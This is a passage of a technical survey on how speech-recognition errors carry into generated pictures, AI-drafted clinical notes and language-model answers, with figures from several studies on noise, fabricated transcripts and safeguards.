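The score also depends on which text the picture is compared with. Lee and colleagues say they used "text transcriptions", which most likely means the original captions. If they had used the recogniser's output, a misrecognised word would hardly affect the score, because a picture of a giraffe matches a transcript that wrongly mentions a giraffe.

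FID is even less suited to finding such errors, because its calculation doesn't involve the prompts. It extracts features from every picture with an image-recognition network and summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of those features. Saeed, Amr and colleagues (2026), in *Speak the Art*, give the formula, where *x* and *y* are the generated and the real pictures:

FID = ‖μₓ − μᵧ‖² + Tr(Σₓ + Σᵧ − 2(ΣₓΣᵧ)^½)

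Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the generated pictures were shuffled so that every user got somebody else's, both sets would keep the same means and covariances, so FID would not change.

### A giraffe and a beagle

Lee and colleagues publish two of VoxStudio's failures. In the first, the written prompt was "traffic sign with graffiti displayed near white building in urban area", but a recogniser's transcript of the recording had "a giraffe" in place of "graffiti". Lee and colleagues attribute the change to the speaker, although it looks like a typical recognition error. SpokenCOCO's recordings come from online workers reading captions aloud, and some of them misread.

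The spelling and sound of the two words support this explanation. "Graffiti" and "giraffe" look alike on the page but sound different, because they begin with different consonants and "graffiti" has an extra syllable. A person reading quickly could easily confuse them, and would naturally add the "a" that "giraffe" needs. A recogniser could also add the "a" to make the phrase grammatical, so only the recording can show whether the speaker said "a giraffe", in which case the transcript is correct.

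The usual scoring, which compares the transcript with the written prompt, would still count the speaker's changes as recogniser errors. It gives a WER of 18%, from one substituted and one inserted word out of eleven, although the WER against what the speaker said is zero. Mansoor and colleagues met the same problem in their dictation test. The small loss of 0.06 between captions and transcripts on SpokenCOCO also includes both the readers' mistakes and Whisper's.

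Misreadings of this kind occur partly because the dataset was made by having people read captions aloud. Someone who wants a picture normally describes it in their own words. They may still say the wrong word, and they hesitate and correct themselves more often than people reading captions do.

In the second failure, VoxStudio confused "bagel" with "beagle" in the prompt "A bagel with a hole in the center sits on a grassy field". The two words differ only in their first vowel. VoxStudio doesn't produce a transcript, so this error shows that a model can confuse similar sounds even without a transcription step.

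In the rest of the sentence, the grass suggests a dog, but the hole in the centre suggests a bagel. A recogniser with a good model of language might have transcribed the word as "bagel" because "a beagle with a hole in the center" is an unlikely phrase. VoxStudio learned from pictures, in which dogs on grass are presumably far more common than bagels on grass. A cascade might have done better, although there is no published comparison for this sentence.

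To find out where an error arose, one has to compare what went into each stage with what came out.

| Source of the error | What to compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Intended words and recording | "Graffiti" read aloud as "a giraffe" |
| Recogniser | Recording and transcript | "Two dogs" transcribed as "ten dogs" |
| Image generator | Transcript and picture | 17 dogs in a picture when the transcript had 15 |
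| Direct model | Recording and picture | "Bagel" turned into a beagle |

A direct model both processes the speech and generates the image, so the picture alone doesn't show whether the speech encoder confused the sounds or the generator was biased towards a familiar scene. Giving the written sentence to ordinary Stable Diffusion could separate these causes. If it generated a bagel, the problem would probably lie in how VoxStudio represents speech, but if it also generated a dog, speech recognition would not be the cause.

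If a cascade transcribes "bagel" as "beagle", the application can show the transcript and let the user correct the word before the picture appears. Without a transcript, the user has to wait for the picture and then guess what went wrong.

A single model that handles both speech and images can still transcribe a spoken request before generating the image. *AR-Omni* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one network that processes text, speech and images as a single sequence of tokens. Its template for spoken image requests is an instruction to transcribe the audio and then generate an image for the transcript. The recording remains in the sequence, so the network could in principle still use it while generating the image, but the instruction refers it to the transcript. The network also transcribes less accurately than Whisper large-v2, a specialised recogniser, with a word error rate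 of 9.4% compared with 2.7% on clean audiobook recordings.

### Speak the Art and a painting robot

In *Speak the Art*, Saeed and colleagues take the direct approach further than VoxStudio. Their speech encoder reduces the entire description to a single vector of 1,024 numbers, and a diffusion model generates the picture from that vector alone. They train the encoder so that its vector resembles CLIP's vector for the matching photograph and differs from the vectors for other photographs. A description with several objects and colours gets the same 1,024 numbers as a short phrase, so some details could be lost even if the encoder recognized every word.

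Saeed and colleagues give "propagated errors" as a reason to avoid transcripts, but they don't run a cascade to measure how often these occur. They mainly compare their system with earlier direct systems and with generators given the correct text. On bird images, their system's FID was 9.76, slightly better than the 10.32 of a similar diffusion model given text. On flowers it was clearly worse, at 25.48 against 14.1. Both tests used synthetic speech with almost no noise, and FID doesn't measure whether an image matches its description.

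Another test of the system used Flickr8k, a set of varied scenes whose English captions people had read aloud. This test assessed content by checking whether a search with the real photograph found the matching generated picture among the 50 closest results. It did for 43.5% of photographs, compared with 16.4% for an older direct system and 50.4% for an older text-based one. The measure doesn't distinguish failures caused by a misunderstood word from those where the generator composed the scene differently.

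Saeed and colleagues gave the same description in English and Arabic to a version of their model trained on both languages. The picture from one language sometimes lacked a feature, such as a colour, that appeared in the picture from the other. This is the closest they come to reporting a word-level error, but they don't count these cases or trace them to particular words.

An older project, *Robot Synesthesia* (Misra, Schaldenbrand and Oh, 2023), used both the transcript and the sound of speech to guide FRIDA, a robot arm that paints with acrylics. Whisper transcribes the speech, and the text determines the painting's subject. A separate network estimates the speaker's emotion from the sound, and that estimate determines the painting's mood. Before the robot paints, a program simulates the brush strokes and repeatedly adjusts them to better match both the text and the emotion.

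This arrangement preserves the tone of voice but doesn't prevent errors from misheard words. If Whisper transcribed "bagel" as "beagle", the program would plan an image of a beagle, and the emotion network couldn't correct it. Misra and colleagues don't report any such case, and they don't mention transcription errors when discussing the system's limitations.

Their experiments would also have revealed few recognition errors. In one survey, 75 people tried to match paintings to eight emotions and succeeded 26.5% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The team gave the program the emotion directly for this test, so no speech recognition took place. Another survey used sounds such as thunder and drilling, again without a transcript. The paintings are also abstract, and many in the emotion test had no recognisable subject, so a viewer would struggle to tell the effect of a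 misheard noun from the robot's style.

### Word errors and wrong objects

There appears to be no published study that links individual recognition errors to individual faults in generated pictures. Such a study would have to record, for each noun, number or colour, whether the transcript had it right and whether the picture did. Suppose the recogniser gets a share *e* of these words wrong. Let *a* be the probability that the picture is wrong about a misheard word and *b* the probability that it is wrong about a correctly transcribed one. The overall share of words that the picture gets wrong is then

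*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*

and the part due to mishearing is *e* × (*a* − *b*). If the recogniser misheard 3% of the words, and the picture was wrong for 80% of those and 10% of the others, mishearing would add 2.4 − 0.3 = 2.1 percentage points to the generator's own 10%. These numbers are invented. For real systems, researchers have measured versions of *e* many times, and tests of whether generators draw the right number of objects give some idea of *b* for numbers. The missing quantity is *a*.

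The value of *a* probably varies a great deal from word to word. If the speaker says "bagel" and the recogniser writes "beagle", the picture will almost never show a bagel, so *a* should be close to 1 for confusions between objects that look different. If the recogniser writes "boat" for "ship", the picture may still satisfy the speaker. A wrong word near the end of a long description may also have no effect on the picture, since Lee and colleagues note that CLIP's text encoder often overlooks the latter part of a sentence.

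Researchers could estimate *a* with existing recordings. They would generate one picture from the correct words and another from the transcript, starting both from the same random noise so that only the wording differs. People who had seen neither text would then list the objects, colours and numbers in each picture. The correct words would have to come from someone who listened to the recording, rather than from the caption the speaker was supposed to read, so that misreadings like the giraffe would not be counted as recognition errors.

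## Clinical notes written from recorded consultations

An ambient scribe is a program that records a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note, which the clinician checks and signs. It is usually a cascade, in which a language model extracts the symptoms, drugs and plans from the transcript. Most statements in a note are either right or wrong, so researchers can trace a misheard word into a note more easily than into a picture.

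### The same consultation with and without noise

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, measured how noise in the room changes the note. They used recordings of 272 simulated consultations in English, about 52 hours in all, with actors playing the patients as in medical school examinations. They mixed noise into each recording at signal-to-noise ratios of 15, 10 and 5 dB, so the speech had about 32, 10 and 3 times the power of the noise. The noise was either steady background sound from an office, a cafeteria and traffic, or other people's speech.

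Whisper large-v3 transcribed every version, and the language model Qwen3-235B turned each transcript into a structured note that included an urgency level. The team gave the language model the same instructions and settings throughout and turned off random sampling in both models, so any difference between two notes on the same consultation should come from the noise.

GPT-5.2 broke the correct, human-made transcripts down into a list of single facts, which physicians corrected and completed. GPT-5.2 then scored each note against this reference list from 1 to 5. A score of 2 means at least one major error that could plausibly increase the risk to the patient, such as a wrong dose or an omitted warning sign, and a score of 1 means a critical failure. The unsafe rate is the percentage of notes that scored 1 or 2.

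The negation error rate is the percentage of consultations in which the transcript affirms at least one clinically relevant item that the speaker denied, such as "fever" for "no fever", or denies one that the speaker affirmed. It measures errors in the transcripts, not in the notes.

| Added noise | WER, steady noise (%) | Negation errors, steady noise (%) | Unsafe notes, steady noise (%) | Negation errors, background speech (%) | Unsafe notes, background speech (%) |
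|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.54 | 19.12 | 13.60 | 19.12 | 13.60 |
| 15 dB | 17.25 | 20.22 | 27.21 | 34.93 | 66.91 |
| 10 dB | 18.02 | 26.10 | 25.74 | 37.50 | 78.68 |
| 5 dB | 20.63 | 39.71 | 40.44 | 51.10 | 91.54 |

Steady noise at 15 dB raised WER by only 0.71 percentage points, but the number of unsafe notes doubled from 37 to 74. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because even if no consultation produced an unsafe note both with and without the noise, a difference of 37 would be about 3.5 standard deviations from zero.

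Background speech did far more damage, and in this case WER clearly reflected it. At 5 dB, WER reached 54.68%, and inserted words rose from 3% to nearly 15% of the words spoken. A recogniser that transcribes every voice it picks up will mix a stranger's words into the transcript, and the language model then has to infer which words are the patient's.

The 0.71-point rise in the error rate under steady noise, which Jiang and colleagues call negligible, amounts to about a dozen additional errors per consultation. The consultations averaged about 11.5 minutes, or roughly 1,700 words at 150 words a minute. The noise also reduced the number of inserted words, which partly offset a 1.22-point rise in substitutions and deletions. That rise is about 21 words per consultation, and any one of them could change a dose or a symptom.

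### Which words did the damage

In one of the paper's examples, a patient could walk "about 3 or 4 flights of stairs" before feeling breathless. In the noisy version, Whisper wrote "three or four steps", which turns a mild limitation into a severe one. Another patient reported intense pain "for the last two hours", but Whisper wrote "the last two days", which could make an emergency look less urgent. A third patient had a red, tender patch of skin but said "I don't see that larger circular rash". Whisper dropped "don't", so the transcript recorded a symptom the patient had denied. The last two examples each contain one word error in a sentence of 11 or 15 words, and both transcripts are grammatical.

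In the fourth example, the noisy transcript for a patient with an aching ankle also contained "Have you noticed blood in your stool at all? I take Metformin." Jiang and colleagues call this a hallucination caused by the background. But if someone in the background said these words, Whisper transcribed them correctly, and the error was attributing them to this consultation. Either way, the note could list a diabetes drug that the patient doesn't take.

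Jiang and colleagues suggest that lost negations explain why steady noise is so harmful. Their figures only partly support this. At 15 dB, the number of consultations with a negation error rose from 52 to 55, an increase far too small to account for the 37 additional unsafe notes. At 10 dB, it rose to 71, while the number of unsafe notes fell slightly, to 70. Other errors must be responsible for most of the increase in unsafe notes at 15 dB, presumably wrong numbers, units and times or lost symptoms, but the paper gives no separate rates for these.

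The assigned urgency hardly changed. With steady noise at 15 dB, 93% of consultations kept the level assigned from the clean recording. A hospital that monitored only urgency would conclude that the noise did little harm.

People repeat themselves, so not every misheard word ends up in the note. In *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation*, Latif, Faisal and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted transcripts and passed them to eight note-writing systems. Repetition elsewhere in the conversation allowed the systems to recover from 38.6% of the errors. Reversed negations and sound-alike medical terms were more likely to reach the note when nothing else in the conversation contradicted them. If a doctor replies "so no circular rash, then", for example, the system may be able to correct a misheard answer from the patient.

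The absolute rates in the noise experiment warrant caution because GPT-5.2 both drafted the reference and scored the notes, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how often physicians agreed with its scores. By another of their measures, 44% of notes made with steady noise at 15 dB contained a false critical warning that was absent from the note on the clean recording, but GPT-5.2 rated only 27% unsafe. These figures are hard to reconcile, since an invented safety-critical finding should receive the lowest score under the scoring rules. A judge that was consistently too strict or too lenient would distort the individual rates more than the comparison between clean and noisy recordings.

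The experiment may overstate the danger, because examiners write such consultations to contain many warning signs and allergies. A misheard word in a routine appointment is less likely to change something important. The experiment also used only one recogniser, from 2023. In the comparison by Ginjala and colleagues, the best recogniser that used a large language model as its decoder lost less accuracy in loud noise than Whisper did.

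### Requiring a quotation for every finding

Jiang and colleagues also tested a three-step safeguard. Qwen3 first drafts the note and attaches an exact quotation from the transcript to each safety-relevant field. The same model then compares the draft with the transcript, and may remove unsupported statements but not add any. Finally, an ordinary program searches the transcript for every quotation, discards any that it cannot find word for word, and empties any high-stakes field that has no quotation left. The original instructions had already told the model to quote its evidence for safety-critical statements. The safeguard adds the comparison with the transcript and a program that enforces the quotation rule.

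| Noise at 5 dB | Unsafe notes without the safeguard (%) | Unsafe notes with the safeguard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady noise | 40.44 | 33.46 |
| Background speech | 91.54 | 70.96 |

This check cannot catch a word that is already wrong in the transcript. "I see that larger circular rash" is an exact quotation from the faulty transcript, so the false symptom passes. "The last two days" and a drug that a stranger mentioned in the background pass for the same reason. The improvement must come mainly from catching statements that the language model itself added or distorted, perhaps because a garbled transcript left more for it to infer. Methods that address transcript errors include correcting the transcript before the note is written and training the note-writing model on simulated recognition errors.

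Emptying a field can also delete a true and important fact, such as a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned but the model misquoted by one word. Jiang and colleagues accept this loss of completeness so that clinicians can trace the statements that remain. They tested the safeguard only at 5 dB, so it is unclear whether it would help or harm notes from quiet rooms, where there are fewer false statements to remove.

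### Clinicians' ratings and automatic measures

Another automatic measure might be a better guide to clinical harm than WER. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) compared a wide range of such measures with clinicians' judgement. The study used 298 patient utterances that speech recognisers had transcribed with errors. Of these, 123 came from real telephone calls after cataract surgery, transcribed by Google's Chirp, and 175 came from mock general practice consultations, transcribed by Deepgram's Nova-3.

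Two ophthalmologists read the correct and transcribed versions of each utterance, along with the preceding turns of the conversation. They judged whether someone who had only the transcript would understand the patient's condition differently. A rating of 0 meant no change, 1 a change with minimal clinical impact, and 2 a change with significant clinical impact. They gave the same rating 79% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

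The instructions for the raters illustrate the problem with two invented examples. In both, the doctor asks whether the patient's eye is painful, and the patient answers, "Well it's not painful, just a bit gritty".

| Transcript | Errors | WER (%) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Well it's painful" | 5 deletions | 62.5 | 2 |
| "not painful, just bit gritty that's all" | 3 deletions, 2 insertions | 62.5 | 0 |

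The two transcripts have the same WER, although one reverses the patient's answer and the other preserves it.

Ellis and colleagues then compared each measure's average for harmless errors with its average for high-impact errors. The differences were generally small. Measures that count shared word sequences separated the two groups worst. Those that use a neural network to compare meanings did best, but they too can rate "some mild pain" and "no mild pain" as similar, because the two phrases share their subject and nearly all their words.

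The way the team chose the utterances limits this result. They excluded perfect transcripts and deliberately added poor ones, so the average WER was 51%. Among transcripts this bad, WER does little to distinguish the dangerous ones. It may still be useful for comparing whole recordings, as in the experiment with background speech.

The team instead had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate the errors. A program repeatedly revised the model's instructions, using utterances the clinicians had already rated. On 50 utterances held back for testing, the model's rating matched the two clinicians' final rating 90% of the time. The clinicians' original ratings matched it 94% and 80% of the time, but they had an advantage because they had settled the final ratings themselves.

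This method requires the model to compare the transcript with the correct words, so it can help a hospital choose a recogniser but cannot warn a doctor of errors during a consultation, when there is no correct transcript. The model could also read the transcript alone and look for implausible statements, but it could miss an error such as "it's painful", which is a plausible answer from someone who has just had eye surgery.

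### Text that nobody spoke

The best-known evidence of fabricated text comes from a study of an early version of Whisper, *Careless Whisper* (2024). Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's service in spring 2023. The recordings came from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group.

The researchers transcribed each recording twice, several days or weeks apart. Fabricated passages usually changed between runs while correctly transcribed words stayed the same, so the researchers looked for fabrications where the two transcripts differed. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added instructions for softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added a recipe with egg wash.

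About 1.4% of the transcripts contained fabricated text. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the fabrications harmful, for example because they described violence or invented names, relationships or illnesses. The method misses any fabrication that was identical in both runs, so the true rate was probably somewhat higher.

Fabrication was more common for people with aphasia (1.7%) than for the control group (1.2%). Their recordings also contained more silence or background sound (41% of the total duration, compared with 15%). Within each group, the recordings that produced fabricated text had slightly longer pauses on average than the others. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that Whisper sometimes generates text from the noise in a pause.

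These rates are out of date. In the spring, the team had found 187 recordings that produced fabricated text, in 312 of their 374 transcripts. When the team ran the same recordings again in December 2023, after an update, only 12 still did. The team found no comparable cases when it tested the 187 recordings on recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. That comparison favours the competitors because the team chose recordings on which Whisper had failed, and another recogniser might fail on different ones.

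Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) examined the cause more directly in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. They gave Whisper large-v3 more than 301,000 recordings without speech, such as traffic, animals, machines and silence. Whisper produced words for 40.3% of them, though a few outputs, such as "meow", were arguably correct. "Thank you" made up a quarter of the outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth, probably because the model was trained on many video subtitles.

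The length of a sound mattered more than its type. In a smaller test, Whisper produced text for 52% of one-second clips, 12% of ten-second clips and 62% of thirty-second clips. When the researchers cut the same sound to different lengths, the text usually changed. When they added ten seconds of sound before or after correctly transcribed speech, 12% of transcripts contained a known fabricated phrase or a repetitive loop. With thirty seconds of added sound, 45% did. Silence alone also triggered such text in 17% of cases. Consultations contain many gaps in speech, while the doctor examines the patient or types.

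The table shows how well several remedies worked on speech with added sounds.

| Remedy | WER (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 104.8 |
| Whisper's own setting for skipping long silences | 39.8 |
| Removing loops and phrases on a list of known fabrications | 17.1 |
| Removing non-speech sections first, with the detector SileroVAD | 8.0 |
| SileroVAD and the list together | 6.5 |

A program that removes fabrications by searching for known phrases cannot include "thank you", the most common one, because patients also say it. Leaving that phrase in a medical note would do little harm. An invented symptom would be far worse, but the program could not find it with this kind of search.

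Removing non-speech sections is effective but can remove speech too, as it did with the whispered messages in the dictation test by Mansoor and colleagues. It might also cut words spoken by a patient who is hoarse or very weak. Making the detector less strict to keep those words will let more silence through to the recogniser.

Newer recognisers seem less prone to fabrication, at least in gaps, judging by Ginjala and colleagues' blanked-out recordings. Continuous steady noise did not cause much fabrication even in Whisper large-v3, since the share of inserted words fell slightly when Jiang and colleagues added such noise.

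But a scribe can invent content even if its recogniser doesn't. According to *The double edged sword: AI scribes in an overstretched NHS*, an opinion piece on BJGP Life, a website for general practitioners, a scribe nearly always returns a summary, even when it has picked up only a few lines of the consultation or none. A complete-looking note therefore hides a microphone failure that an empty transcript would make obvious.

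### Three commercial scribes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Most were recordings of simulated appointments, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. A language model searched the 565 notes for errors and proposed 5,898 that it considered important. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third decided when they disagreed. The 618 findings that remained correspond to roughly 265 distinct errors in 177 notes (31.3%).

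Some of the errors look like misheard words. One scribe replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. When a patient's name was unintelligible in the recording, the note gave it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Another patient complained of chest pain, and their answer about allergies was inaudible. The note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold an important treatment for a heart attack.

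Many other errors cannot come from mishearing. Fox and colleagues played recordings to two of the scribes but gave the third, Scribe A, written transcripts. Scribe A still made errors in 21.3% of its notes, compared with 40.4% and 42.3% for the other two, and all 53 findings classed as omitted diagnoses came from its notes. The other two scribes also described physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations, where no examination could have taken place.

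The difference between 21% and about 41% may not be due to speech recognition alone, because the three products also use different software to write the notes. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking them. To isolate the effect of speech recognition errors, someone would have to give the same product both the recording and the correct transcript of each consultation and compare the two notes.

The overall rate also depends heavily on how strictly reviewers judge proposed errors. Fox and colleagues reviewed about a fifth of the notes again with the same model and settings, but replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one. The share of proposed errors that the model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one accepted error rose from 28% to 97%.

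Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the strict count included. Of the included findings, they upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12, which suggests that nearly all the counted errors are real. They also judged all 13 rejected findings in their samples to be genuine, so the strict count probably leaves out real errors. But the clinicians accepted nearly everything they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree.

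### Reports from the health service

Evidence from real appointments is less systematic. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 general practitioners in the United Kingdom, and 141 of them used an AI scribe. Among these users, 45 saw errors often or always, and 20 reported errors with significant to critical implications. More than half still considered the scribe's notes better than standard ones. The survey covers only errors that the doctors noticed.

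Healthwatch England, a statutory watchdog for patients, began its research for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) after patients reported that scribes had caused errors in their medical records. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes several cases that Healthwatch England collected. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name. Another recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it.

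In the most alarming case, a patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The test result was "null demyelination", but the scribe had left out "null". The speech recogniser may have missed the word, or the language model may have dropped it while writing the summary. Finding out which happened would require the recording and the transcript, and the published account includes neither.

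Stanciuc reports that 27 different scribes are in use in the English health service. The regulator has not classified them as medical devices, so they don't have to pass the safety and effectiveness tests required of such devices before use.

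## Spoken questions and instructions given to language models

When someone asks a voice assistant a question, the transcript usually goes straight to a language model, and the person receives only the answer. The person then has no transcript to check, whereas a doctor can check a note against their memory of the consultation. This makes the model the last part of the system that could catch a misheard word.

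### What a model can do with a wrong word

Sometimes the model can infer the intended word from context. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions with a few words replaced by homophones, as in "Miguel uses 2 pads of paper a weak". The models answered almost as accurately as they did without the errors.

The model can also treat a misrecognised word as correct. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a caller who wants to change a delivery date. The recogniser gets one digit of the tracking number wrong, and the model sends the wrong number to the courier's system.

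Finally, the model can replace one wrong word with another. In *Lost in Transcription*, Havare, Mittal and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-30B to correct the transcript of a Hindi question about software builds. Its corrected version was about bootloaders.

To repair an error, the model has to detect the wrong word and infer the right one. Both are easier when the error produces nonsense. In one of Havare and colleagues' examples, a recogniser turned "realloc()", a function that resizes a block of memory, into "real lock open close parentheses". The phrase is absurd, and the rest of the question mentions a typical memory error, so someone who knows programming could guess the function. In another, "Tool to track #include dependencies" became "Tool to track cache include dependencies", presumably because the voice pronounced the symbol as "hash". Caches are also common in programming, so this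 question still looks reasonable.

The difference follows from the rules of probability. If the recogniser wrote *t*, the probability that the speaker said *w* is proportional to

P(*w* | context) × P(*t* | *w*)

where P(*w* | context) is how well *w* fits the rest of the sentence, and P(*t* | *w*) is how often the recogniser writes *t* when someone says *w*. Suppose it writes "fifty" for 97% of spoken "fifties" and 3% of spoken "fifteens", and that both numbers fit the sentence equally well. When the transcript contains "fifty", the speaker said "fifteen" only 3% of the time. The model's best choice is to keep "fifty", so even a perfect reasoner would pass this error on.

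Suppose that "realloc" fits its sentence 1,000 times better than "real lock", and that the recogniser writes "real lock" 30% of the time when the speaker says "realloc" and 97% of the time when the speaker says "real lock". If the transcript contains "real lock", the odds that the speaker said "realloc" are about 300 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they show why a model should correct a transcript only when it has evidence from the context. Models don't always use that evidence, and Havare and colleagues list the "real lock" question among those that led to wrong answers.

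*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* found that most substitutions that changed the meaning but still made sense in context also sounded similar to the right word. Nonsensical substitutions, such as "British cars and power" for the energy suppliers "British Gas, NPower", are easier to spot.

### Questions about a Korean text

In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) tested whether stronger language models handle faulty transcripts better. They converted 1,500 written questions into speech with a synthetic voice, added noise at seven levels, and transcribed the recordings with Whisper large-v3. Four language models then answered each question using an error-free passage that contained the answer, so only the question could contain errors.

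Because Korean word spacing is inconsistent, Jung and Choi counted wrong characters instead of wrong words. They scored answers by F1, which measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one. The first row of the table gives each model's F1 on the correct written questions, and the other rows give the percentage of that score that remained.

| Question | Wrong characters (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | SOLAR-10.7B | Qwen2.5-32B | EXAONE-3.5-32B |
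|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text (F1 × 100) | 0 | 81.9 | 66.3 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| No added noise | 3.2 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| SNR 5 dB | 6.9 | 97 | 96 | 97 | 96 |
| SNR 0 dB | 11.4 | 93 | 94 | 94 | 93 |
| SNR −5 dB | 25.8 | 81 | 84 | 84 | 83 |
| SNR −10 dB | 49.8 | 63 | 71 | 68 | 67 |

The stronger models did not lose a smaller share of their scores. In the loudest noise, SOLAR, the weakest of the four, kept the largest share. Jung and Choi conclude that the recogniser had discarded information that no later model could restore. Their conclusion fits the calculation above, but all four models date from 2024 or earlier, and a much more capable model might use the passage to recover more of what was lost.

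Each error lowered F1 more when there were many errors. EXAONE lost about 0.2 points of F1 for each percentage point of wrong characters in quiet recordings, and nearly 0.6 points when the noise was louder than the speech. A question with one misrecognized word often still has enough correct words to identify the answer, but fewer remain as errors increase.

One wrong character in a Korean transcript can change the meaning of a question, because each character is a syllable and many Korean word elements of Chinese origin are only one syllable long. In one transcript of a question about a dynasty's calendar, "Qing dynasty" became "first dynasty". Qwen2.5-7B's F1 was 64.7 on 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character, compared with 81.9 on correct text for the full set. The comparison is loose because questions that are easy to mishear may also be harder to answer.

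Jung and Choi also added a sentence to the prompt, warning that the question came from a speech recogniser and asking the model to infer what the speaker meant. The added sentence made almost no difference to the two larger models and lowered SOLAR's average F1 from 60.6 to 56.9. A general warning doesn't indicate which word is wrong, and it may lead a model to reinterpret words that are right.

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, built on the same language model as Qwen2.5-7B but receiving the sound directly, scored higher than the cascade at every noise level. In the loudest noise, it scored 63.0 and the cascade scored 51.8. With no added noise, it scored 85.0, which is higher than the 81.9 Qwen2.5-7B scored with perfect text, so part of its lead must come from something other than avoiding transcription errors.

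### Speaking compared with typing

Typing questions also introduces errors. Hu and colleagues compared typed and spoken input by altering written test questions in arithmetic, programming, science and general knowledge. To imitate typing, a program added errors such as letters from neighbouring keys, swapped letters and missing spaces. To imitate speech, a language model rewrote each question as someone might say it, either casually, with "um" and false starts, or as in a prepared talk. Other versions imitated dictation software that tidies or shortens what the user said.

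The six spoken versions lowered accuracy by an average of 9.7% relative to the original questions, and the six kinds of typing error lowered it by 3.0%. Much of the difference came from the spoken version that compressed the question, which lowered accuracy by 24.1%. According to a language model used as a judge, 27% of the compressed questions no longer had the same meaning as the originals. Without the compressed version, the average loss for the spoken versions was 6.8%, still more than twice the loss from typing errors.

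The result depends on the assumed number of typing errors. Accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words contained an error. On one set of arithmetic problems, it fell by 30 to 40 percentage points when some kinds of error affected every word.

Hu and colleagues examined 20 arithmetic problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved in writing but not in the casual spoken version. In 11 of the failures, the model misunderstood what a fact applied to, and none of the 20 was a calculation error. In one problem, a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and the model had to work out how many more times two DVDs could be played after one had been played 356 times and the other 135. It correctly calculated (1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509 from the written version, but with the rambling spoken version it applied the limit to both discs together and calculated 1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509.

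Removing the "ums" from the spoken version didn't help, so the sentence structure seems to matter more. Letting a model reason at length before answering helped with typing errors but hardly at all with spoken phrasing, although Hu and colleagues tested this with only one model, on 164 problems.

The experiment used no audio and no speech recogniser, so it measures how much spoken phrasing and automatic tidying reduce performance but provides little evidence about mishearing. The only recognition errors it simulated were homophones, with at most three per question and no number words. The typing errors did not change digits either. Jung and Choi excluded every question that contained digits, so neither study shows what happens when "fifteen" is misheard as "fifty".

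Across all the alterations, the share of original tokens preserved was the best predictor of harm. Compression preserved only 52% of them, while homophones preserved 99%. This measure would probably fail to predict the harm from a misheard number, which changes the answer but leaves nearly every token in place.

### Spoken programming questions

Programming requests contain many words that are rare in a general recogniser's training data. Havare and colleagues give examples of errors such as "a sink" for "async", "ask key" for "ASCII" and "get your info" for the function name "getUserInfo". Spoken symbols often disappear or turn into ordinary words, so "==" may be lost, and "print_sum" can become "print sum". The two sound nearly identical but have different meanings in code.

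Havare and colleagues counted wrong speech sounds as well as wrong words. Transcribing "print_sum" as "print some" is a serious written error, but the two sound almost the same, so a later model may be able to recover the name from how the phrase sounds. If the sounds are wrong too, the model has much less information for recovering the name.

One study measured the effect of recognition errors on a search for code that matched an English question. With the written questions, the right code was among the first five results 92% of the time. With speech recognition transcripts, this fell to 87%, and a separate correction step brought it back to 90%. The loss is fairly small, probably because a search can use the rest of the question when one term is wrong. The speech was also synthetic, which should make it easier to recognise than the speech of a student with an unfamiliar accent.

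### Which words are worth correcting

Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, varied both the number of errors and the kind of word affected. They turned conversations into synthetic speech, added echo and increasing amounts of office noise, and transcribed the audio with a small version of Whisper. Including the correct text, they had seven sets of transcripts, with word error rates from 0 to about 90%. Four language models used these transcripts to summarise meetings, answer questions about interviews and court cases, and label utterances as statements, questions and so on.

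The team varied the kind of error by restoring only one type of word at a time. In one transcript, "We certainly see it, as employers" had become "We certainly seen it as lawyers". Restoring the nouns brought back "employers" but left "seen" uncorrected.

For each model and task, the team plotted the score against WER and found the WER at which the score became significantly lower than with correct text. For summaries, this threshold lay between 7% and 30%, depending on the model. A larger test would detect smaller losses and lower the threshold, so it doesn't mark a safe level of error. Models can also appear tolerant of errors because they do badly even with correct text. This was the main reason that the curves for the labelling task were nearly flat and the thresholds lay between 44% and 71%.

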